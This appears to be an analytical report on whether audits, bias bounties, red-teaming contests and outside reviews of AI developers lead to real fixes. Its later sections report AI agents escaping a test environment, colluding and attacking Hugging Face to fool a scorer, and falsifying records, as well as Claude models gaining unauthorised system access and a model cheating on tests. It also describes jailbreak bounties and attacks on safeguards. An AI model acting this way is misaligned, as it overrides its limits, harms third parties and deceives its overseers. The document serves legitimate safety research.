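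Comparing the same ad with and without the system gives good evidence of the system's effect, but it can't show that the public audits caused Meta to build it. The audits probably helped to bring about the government's case. Publicity alone had not been enough to get Meta to fix the problem, perhaps because of the cost. Microsoft could fix its face analysis program and sell a more accurate product, whereas Meta's fix made advertising more expensive for its customers. The Justice Department said that the agreement would keep Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. Researchers could now repeat the paired ads to see whether delivery has stayed as even without that oversight.

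### Three editions of the Transparency Index

Companies may respond to one embarrassing audit and lose interest once attention moves on. Repeated scoring could keep up the pressure. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored major AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The researchers' stated aim in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was to encourage developers to share more information, and they planned from the start to change the indicators as the technology changed.

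| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | A revised 100 |
| Source of information | Public documents that the researchers found | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for six |

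The rise in the second edition was at least partly real. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, and average scores rose in all three of its areas: the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use. All eight developers in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points, though OpenAI gained only one. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They did so in reports requested for the index, so the index probably prompted much of the disclosure. Some disclosures were easy to make, as when several companies stated that they had not used human labour to create training data.

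The average then fell by about 17 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a return to 2023 levels, but the indicators, the companies assessed and how much the companies disclosed all changed at the same time.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators more demanding and added others to reflect new developments. For example, all seven indicators on monitoring after release belong to a new category. A company that disclosed the same facts as before could therefore lose points, so scores from 2023 and 2025 aren't directly comparable.

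New companies also lowered the average. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and Midjourney and xAI got only 14 points each. But the new companies explain only part of the drop, because returning companies lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

The differences between these companies are more informative than the average. If the new indicators had only been harder for everyone, Meta and Amazon should have lost similar amounts. The 27-point gap suggests that Meta's disclosures also became less complete relative to Amazon's, although the new indicators may have suited some companies better than others. Mistral's score may also have fallen because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers had to search for its information themselves.

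Some companies certainly disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top three scorers. The researchers could also score the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators to find out how much of the overall fall in scores came from companies disclosing less.

The history so far suggests that public scoring can prompt disclosure but can't guarantee that it lasts. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a company that loses interest in the index can expect a lower score. Wan and colleagues also suggest that the largest developers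 want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. IBM's score of 95 shows that at least one company could disclose much more.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its developer behaves well. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned a point for naming the software that collects its training data from the web and explaining how site owners can opt out. It earned none for the size of its training data, which it called proprietary. Under the same scoring, a developer can earn the point on the pay and conditions of the people who create training data by stating that it doesn't know what they are, which may be honest but doesn't help the workers.

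### Whether users were better off

The five cases differ in how close the measurements came to the people whom the systems affect.

| Case | What the researchers measured | What changed | Evidence of benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Errors on photographs of politicians | Fewer errors at all three named companies | None beyond the test photographs |
| Health-risk score | Illness among patients with equal scores | 84% less bias in a test on existing records | None reported |
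| Epic sepsis model | Predictions during real hospital visits | A more accurate second version | A smaller share of false alarms; effect on deaths unknown |
| Meta's ad delivery | Who saw paired ads, and at what cost | More even delivery of ads with a housing label | Fairer shares, but fewer people reached |
| Transparency Index | Public disclosure by developers | A rise, then a fall under revised indicators | Not measured |

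Meta's case shows why it is risky to assume that fixing a system helps the people it affects. Meta met the settlement's target, and Guidehouse confirmed it, yet fewer people saw the test ads. Counting how many people from each group found a home through an ad, for example, would come closer to measuring the harm the law was meant to prevent, but advertisers and Meta would have to share far more data.

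In every case, at least one of the researchers who measured the change had worked on an earlier audit of the same product or company. These researchers knew the systems well and could repeat their own methods exactly, but they also had a professional interest in showing that their work had mattered. Other researchers can check some of the results. Imana and his co-authors published their data, for example, and anyone who can buy an ad on Meta can repeat their test.

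Well-known cases probably also make audits look more effective than they usually are. Researchers have more reason to revisit a product when its maker has announced a change, and an audit that a company ignored may never get a follow-up. Even if all three companies in Gender Shades improved because of the audit, that doesn't mean most companies would.

A stronger study could start with a larger group of similar products, such as 40 programs that screen job applicants. Researchers would test all 40, publish the results for a randomly chosen 20, and retest all 40 on new cases six months later. The unpublished 20 would supply the earlier measurement that Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos. However, the researchers would know about faults in those 20 products and stay silent for six months while the programs went on rejecting people. They could shorten the delay, or warn all 40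 companies privately at the start and randomise only the publicity. The second option would measure the effect of adding publicity to a private warning, but not the effect of the warning itself.

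## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

Bounties and contests invite outsiders to look for flaws, whereas the researchers who audited face analysis software and Meta's ads did so uninvited. Organisers often publish how many people took part and what they found, but seldom what the developer fixed. The best public record of a fix followed by new tests concerns Anthropic's misuse filters.

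### Twitter's image crop and its bias bounty

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted on Twitter that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, and the most popular drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). The cropping program, in use since 2018, predicted where people would look first in a picture and centred the crop there.

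*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), by the Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested the program on randomly paired photographs and confirmed part of the complaint. The company's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), reports that the program's choices differed from an even split by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. Users had also complained that the program focused on women's bodies, but only about three crops in 100 missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports jersey.

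Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic crop, because even a perfectly balanced program would take the choice away from the person posting the photo. Twitter began testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and had released them to everyone on its phone apps by May. The company presented this work as a response to its users, so their unpaid complaints very probably caused the change.

The bounty ran afterwards, from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Anyone could examine the cropping code, report a bias, and explain whom it harmed. More than 30 individuals and teams entered. Most entries arrived in the last hours, and staff had less than 48 hours to grade them. Four judges, including Twitter's head of security, then chose the winners.

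Bias bounties are harder to judge than security bounties because people disagree about what counts as a harmful bias, whereas a hacker either gets into a system or doesn't. In its bias bounty, Twitter gave points for the type of harm, for explaining its effect on a community and for the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to awarding points for the number of people affected, since small groups such as trans people can suffer the worst harms. This scoring gave entrants less reason to look for those harms.

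Bogdan Kulynych, who won Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty challenge, showed that the company's image-cropping program preferred young, slim, light-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it seldom picked out people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured English over Arabic text in memes. An earlier study by Twitter's staff had covered only race and sex. *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that several entries described similar harms. The entrants may have begun to exhaust the obvious biases, or they may all have started from the same news stories.

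In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril pointed out that five winners shared $7,000 and about 25 other entrants got nothing. He quoted a member of Twitter's ethics team who said at the awards ceremony that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". If she was right, the contest was cheap for Twitter and found the biases much faster than the team would have, though she was speaking for the team that organised it.

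The bounty did not cause Twitter to remove the crop, because the removal was already under way. Its most direct effect on the company was a plan to use the contest's scoring rules in Twitter's own risk assessments. Gizmodo reported that the company eliminated the team behind the bounty in November 2022, after Elon Musk took over, so the plan may not have lasted long.

### Two years at DEF CON

At the August 2023 DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested chatbots from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI (Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the testing with SeedAI and AI Village. Mislove (2023), an official in the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind.

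The contestants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics over two and a half days, according to the organisers' summary on the website OODA Loop. They made 2,702 submissions, or about 16 for every 100 conversations. This ratio depends on what contestants chose to ask and submit, so it isn't a failure rate for the chatbots. More skilled contestants would have produced a higher ratio from the same models.

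The types of fault found were more informative than the total number. ITPro Today reported that it was rather hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules but easy to get them to state falsehoods. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should put more work into accuracy. The published results cover only one round, so they don't show whether any of the eight developers did so, which would have required testing later versions on the same tasks. Staff from Cohere and Google, whose models were in the contest, helped write the report, and the companies involved saw it before publication. The authors say they analysed the results independently.

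CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the 2024 contest "less flashy and more procedural". Contestants all tested OLMo, a model with public weights, using the same open-source testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. They now had to find flaws that the model card had missed, rather than a clever prompt that worked once, as the winner of the best-submission prize explained in another CSET article. A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how it behaves. If a card said that the model refused to give medical doses, for example, a contestant might win by showing that it often gave them.

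*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes how a panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, ruled on changes to the documentation, and paid contestants who had shown that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. The panel had an interest in defending its model, but unlike an outside jury, it could act on a good report at once.

Unlike the 2023 event, the 2024 contest therefore linked each reward to a possible correction, though only to the model card and not to the model itself. A corrected card can still prevent harm if a programmer reads it and chooses a different model for a medical product. For a model that people have already downloaded, a warning may also be the only remedy that reaches everyone. McGregor and colleagues drew practical lessons from the exercise about reporting flaws and staffing a safety programme, but they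 didn't measure whether better documentation led to fewer accidents.

### Anthropic's filters, before and after a redesign

Anthropic protects some of its chatbots with Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *jailbreak* is an input that bypasses such safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak is a single approach that works on most or all questions in a field. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker would not need a new approach for each question.

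For its first bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing them by experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, but nobody found one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 3,242 and 7,417. However, the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic revised it.

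Anthropic then opened the revised system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and staff decided whether a successful method was universal. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had offered $30,000 in prizes on the third day and eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

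It would be easy to conclude that the prototype was safer than its successor, but the difference could be luck. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, and that each hour of work has the same chance of success. The chance that they find none in 4,720 hours is then:

chance of no finds = e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 28%

The two tests also used different questions and rules. If nobody wins a bounty's main prize, the filter is probably hard to beat, but someone may still be able to beat it.

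The filters later went through a fuller cycle of testing and repair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red teaming exposed two kinds of weakness in the older filters, which checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic replaced them with a filter that reads each answer together with its request. It then made the new design use much less computation by sending only suspicious conversations to the larger filter. Red teamers attacked each version, and the company counted a flaw as serious if one attack method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

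| Filter design | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Methods that beat all eight questions | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 |
| Joint check of request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 |
| Joint check in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 |

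Developers can always make a filter harder to beat by having it refuse more requests, so the refusal rate matters too. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% Sharma and colleagues had reported for their system.

This comes closer to an improvement in outcomes than anything the other contests have produced. Anthropic measured flaws in much the same way before and after the redesign, and the red teamers kept inventing new attacks, so the company couldn't prepare for a fixed list of prompts. But the counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The chatbots behind the filters, some of the questions, and the bounty's payment rules also changed between versions. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of chatbot made little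 difference, because the filter largely determines how well the whole system resists attack.

A bounty can miss vulnerabilities. Red teamers in the bounty in the table's third row found no method that worked on all eight questions, but experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The public's share of the improvement is harder to determine. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the winners and other participants in the February test with strengthening Claude's protections, but HackerOne runs such contests as a business and gave no measurements. Cunningham and colleagues credit red teaming in general and thank HackerOne for its support, but they do not attribute the redesign to the February test. Some of the red teamers were Anthropic staff, who might have found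 the same weaknesses later.

Anthropic has kept paying people to attack its filters. In May 2025 it moved the participants in a follow-up bounty to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also uses the current programme to check whether its monitoring systems detect the attacks. A developer whose monitoring works can respond to a jailbreak even if the person who found it never reports it.

### Contests on open models and on agents

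In August 2025 OpenAI ran a contest on the competition site Kaggle to find vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone could download, modify and sell in their own products. A company can't replace downloaded copies of a model as easily as it can replace a filter on its own servers. The contest offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported vulnerabilities, such as hidden motives or deliberate underperformance. Entrants presented their findings to a judging panel.

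Weedon (2025) observed in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that entrants had white-box access to these models, but that OpenAI could no longer enforce safeguards on the copies or withdraw them. The company said that every new issue could become a reusable test. Such tests could help it improve later models and warn developers who build on the current ones. To show an improvement, OpenAI would have to publish a later model's results on these tests.

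Weedon also questioned the focus on novelty. Because OpenAI paid only for new vulnerabilities, entrants had no reason to check whether it had dealt with the old ones, and she found it unclear which vulnerabilities counted as old. A developer could run such a contest every year, find new flaws each time and never learn whether known problems, such as weaker performance in some languages, had improved.

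The security company Gray Swan holds contests that test many developers' models at once. In September 2024 it opened its Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, said that in the first competition some models broke their rules within minutes, and clever contestants could usually get even the best-protected ones to do so within about a day. He said developers have since made their models substantially more robust (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

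He is well placed to know, but Gray Swan also earns money by testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The contests have changed along with the models. Early contestants mostly tried to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot. Contestants now try to hijack agents, AI systems that browse the web and carry out tasks, which takes more technical skill. To separate the effect of better models from that of harder contests, Gray Swan could have new contestants attempt the 2024 tasks on current models and compare the hours they need with the hours needed in 2024.

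Fredrikson also said that fewer people are able and willing to do the work now that it is harder. About 15,000 people had joined the original Arena's online community, and he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. This could make time to first success a misleading measure of safety, because a model also seems to hold out longer when the best attackers have lost interest.

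Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with beginners' challenges, training certificates and its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents, with new scenarios each week until November 2. The company runs the agents in simulated environments and watches for signs that any have escaped. A person must direct each agent, and Kahn reports that Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Kahn's account of the relaunch does not mention any repairs that resulted from earlier rounds.

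### The charge of security theatre

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues raised the charge that AI red teaming is security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Weedon made a similar point about OpenAI's contest in 2025, arguing that outsiders can't tell "genuine safety infrastructure" from "accountability theater" unless a developer explains how findings affect its decisions. She asked developers to report which risks they chose to fix and why, and whether the findings led to real changes or only to documentation.

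The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest defended public red teaming as essential to understanding a technology whose workings and effects people are only starting to understand. Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser who had also started Twitter's bias bounty, told CyberScoop that they were trying to tackle "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings". Outsiders in Twitter's contest found biases that staff had not looked for in their own study, which supports her view.

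This defence is about finding flaws, while Weedon's complaint is about what happens afterwards. A contest can teach people a lot about chatbots without leading to any changes in them. The charge of theatre is strongest against the 2023 event, because eight developers got credit for taking part but the public received no account of any repairs. It is weakest against Anthropic's bounties, because the company published the failures of its old filters and tested the new ones. Even so, Anthropic chose the questions, paid the red teamers and wrote up the results itself.

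A developer could largely settle whether its own contests lead to improvements by publishing a list of accepted reports, with the date it learned of each flaw, what it changed, and the failure rate before and after. Readers would then see how many reports led to no improvement. The developer could withhold details that would help attackers.

### Legal protection and a shared reporting channel

Contests protect only participants who follow the rules. In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a way to protect everyone else, based on practice in software security.

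The legal part of the proposal is a *safe harbour*, a developer's public commitment not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. The developer would publish rules of engagement, and the commitment would hold unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken them. This would help most where terms of service forbid ordinary testing methods. However, one company's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company whose software the test also touches. A developer could also write rules so narrow that they protect hardly anyone.

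The group also wants each developer to set up a proper reporting programme, as many offer only an email address. Under the proposal, a researcher could report a flaw anonymously and stay in contact while staff reproduced it and worked on a fix. Anonymity would help people who don't trust the safe harbour, though it may make a researcher's record harder to judge.

The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that affects five companies' chatbots and tells only one company. That company may fix its product while the other four stay exposed, and if it announces the fix, attackers may learn what to try on the others. The center could warn all five companies and arrange a common date for publication. It would also have to find companies that have built an affected model into their own products,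 often without telling the public.

These proposals deal with access and reporting. They would not force anyone to fix a flaw, though a coordinator that kept dated records could reveal which developers were slow to fix theirs.

### The cost of sorting reports

Easier reporting also brings in more bad reports, and AI has made those very easy to write. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, restructured its security bounty in July 2026 to cope with a growing queue. One stated aim was to cut "low-effort and AI-generated reports" (GitHub, 2026), though GitHub didn't say how many it had received. GitHub doesn't object to researchers using AI, but many reports lacked proof that the supposed flaw could do any harm.

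This can quickly overwhelm a programme. Suppose a company gets 100 reports a month, 20 of which describe real flaws, and each report takes an hour to check. Staff spend five hours per real flaw. If another 900 machine-written reports arrive each month and nine of them are right, staff need 1,000 hours to find 29 flaws, or about 34 hours each. If they have only 200 hours a month, 800 reports go unread, and these may include most of the 20 good reports that people wrote.

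GitHub responded by limiting who can submit and paying its best researchers more. Newcomers get up to four submissions to establish a record on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in an invitation-only one. Researchers qualify for an invitation with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium or seven low.

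This should save a lot of staff time, but it favours people who have already succeeded, whereas Maillart and colleagues advised companies to recruit newcomers. The four trial submissions still give newcomers a chance, and GitHub describes the public programme as a route into the private one. It is uncertain whether enough newcomers will take that route for $250, the new reward for a minor flaw.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000, including bonuses. The highest basic reward stayed at $100,000. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* had reported its rise from $20,000 in 2025. The bigger change was below the maximum, where the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI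 pays extra for a reliable demonstration of the flaw and for a researcher's past record. Like GitHub, it is paying people to do more of the checking before they submit. Its engineers also use the company's own models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, so AI may do some of the work that it creates.

Flaws in a model's behaviour take more work to check, because staff may have to repeat an attack many times. OpenAI's separate safety bounty accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports much easier to confirm, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten. A criminal who tried such an attack on ten users would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

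The journalist Tom Quinn reported that OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, which is less than a tenth of the top basic reward for a security flaw. In 2021, Kayser-Bril attributed a similar gap to who bears the loss. A security breach loses the company customers and can bring legal duties, while the people harmed by a biased system often aren't its customers. OpenAI pays more for some safety flaws. In July 2026, it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on dangerous biology to $50,000, but only applicants it selects are eligible, and they must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

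## Outside experts' testing and review at frontier AI companies

Bug bounties and contests give many people a brief look at a product, but a few expert teams have worked with AI developers for weeks or months, often with access that bounty hunters don't get. The clearest record of fixes resulting from this work dates from 2025, when American and British government teams tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

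### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Safety Institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes have since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On September 12, 2025, each company published an account of what the testers had found.

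OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the fastest repair, which was to ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that could sometimes have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then they found a combined attack that worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

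A less persistent team might have recorded the same flaws as harmless. The attack also required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and the weaknesses of AI models, so a team with only one of those skills could easily have missed it.

The vendors named in Gender Shades took between 66 and 190 days to release new versions. But the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were partly conventional software bugs, so OpenAI's speed in fixing them doesn't show how fast it could correct a model's behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix.

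AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. Starting in May 2025, its team tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of these, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to no change.

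The testers had prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also turned off its account-banning system while they worked. These conditions let them find flaws faster than a criminal could, as the experiments on access would suggest, so the number of flaws they found overstates the danger to the public.

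AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Its testers needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole system, and they set off many warnings while developing them. They also knew the system much better by then, which should have made attacks easier. Attacks became harder anyway, which suggests a real improvement, though the testers may also have used up their best ideas. OpenAI could have shown the size of the gain by publishing the hours of work per successful attack in May and in August.

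Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the Constitutional Classifiers, the filters also featured in its bounties. The government teams found weaknesses before and after the filters were deployed, and Anthropic patched several. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, which is better than blocking a single attack. It was still using another recent jailbreak to improve the filters when it published the account.

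Anthropic let the testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close to succeeding. It concluded that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

Almost everything the public knows about these repairs comes from the two companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work took place and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and pointed to the same posts. The institutes would probably have objected to a false account, so it is reasonable to believe the repairs happened. But neither institute published its own measurements of how much the safeguards improved.

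The testing is also voluntary. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected US organisations could use the model at the time, which limited how many people were exposed to any flaws. AISI could still test it later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

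### How METR's criticism changed a risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible *sabotage risk*, its term for the risk that models act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

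The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, shows what outside criticism changed. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic sent METR a draft about Claude Opus 4.6, including passages it intended to withhold from the public. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent a draft review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

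METR called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. The two that it dropped were:

- Anthropic had argued that training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals, but the argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results. METR thought that such goals could also arise in other stages.
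- The report did not state clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR wanted claims that someone could test and possibly refute.

The minor issues were of the same kind. In two places, for example, METR could not follow the reasoning behind a statement.

All eight issues concerned the report's evidence or arguments, so Anthropic improved the report by resolving them. None required a change to the model or its safeguards. The review also came too late to delay the launch of Opus 4.6, which had already been public for weeks.

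A better document can still contribute to safety later. If a report states which abilities would make a model dangerous, another team can test the next model for those abilities. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the earlier one, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Readers of that version can see what Anthropic's staff had overlooked or left unclear.

METR also made recommendations that could reduce the risk directly. One was to extend the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in five sessions and the monitor examines a random 10%. The chance that it examines at least one of the five is:

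1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Full coverage would bring that to 100%, though the monitor would still have to recognise the content it covered. If Anthropic made this change because of METR's advice, the review would have made the system safer as well as improving the report.

Six significant issues remained in the final review. METR was mainly concerned that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave well only during them. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. In METR's own trials, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR hadn't checked the two models the same way.

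METR also criticised the evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought they might have felt pressure to do so.

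The survey would be weak evidence even without that problem. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, the largest share of "yes" answers among all staff that would be consistent with none in the sample, at 95% confidence, would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

Staff could also be wrong about what the model can do, so METR recommended testing its abilities more rigorously.

In May METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger that AI might automate research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising a survey. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public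 reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

In this review, independent experts agreed with Anthropic but found its evidence inadequate. The second finding was more useful, and a headline reporting only the agreement would have been true but would have omitted it.

METR's access also gave it information that Anthropic hadn't published. Anthropic told METR privately about problems with the method of one experiment, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, which made it slightly less worrying but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

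### An incident that Anthropic's own search missed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set the search had missed. They scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

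*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later, much wider search. An initial scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to find the fourth incident. Anthropic's staff might have found it eventually, though they missed it in their first search. The incident also bears out METR's suspicion in March that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways nobody had yet detected. METR's list of the model's known misbehaviour, written about two months after the incident, did not include it. Even reviewers who can question a developer's reasoning can't assess evidence that the developer hasn't found.

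### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI risk.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their work at OpenAI alongside their findings. They worked there for a total of six days, without payment, and answered seven agreed questions, mostly about July 7–13. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the work's scope and terms. It also commented on their draft, and they edited the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity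 and tone.

On the same day, August 26, OpenAI published its own 37-page account of the events before, during and after the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company admitted that it hadn't known about the breach until a week after it happened, and that early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI said it had since improved its monitoring and the isolation of models under test.

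The outside experts' 91-page report focuses on the agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Media reports had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers, but they expected that the scorer might reject any they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack. OpenAI might do more good by removing impossible tasks from such tests, or by rewarding agents for reporting that they can't complete one.

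Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the *Brief independent investigation*, reports that agents had deliberately falsified part of the record in more than 7% of the transcripts the team examined. All the observed falsifications were small, obvious attempts, and they seldom seemed intended to deceive people. But auditors rely on such records, and a more capable agent might falsify them in ways that are harder to notice.

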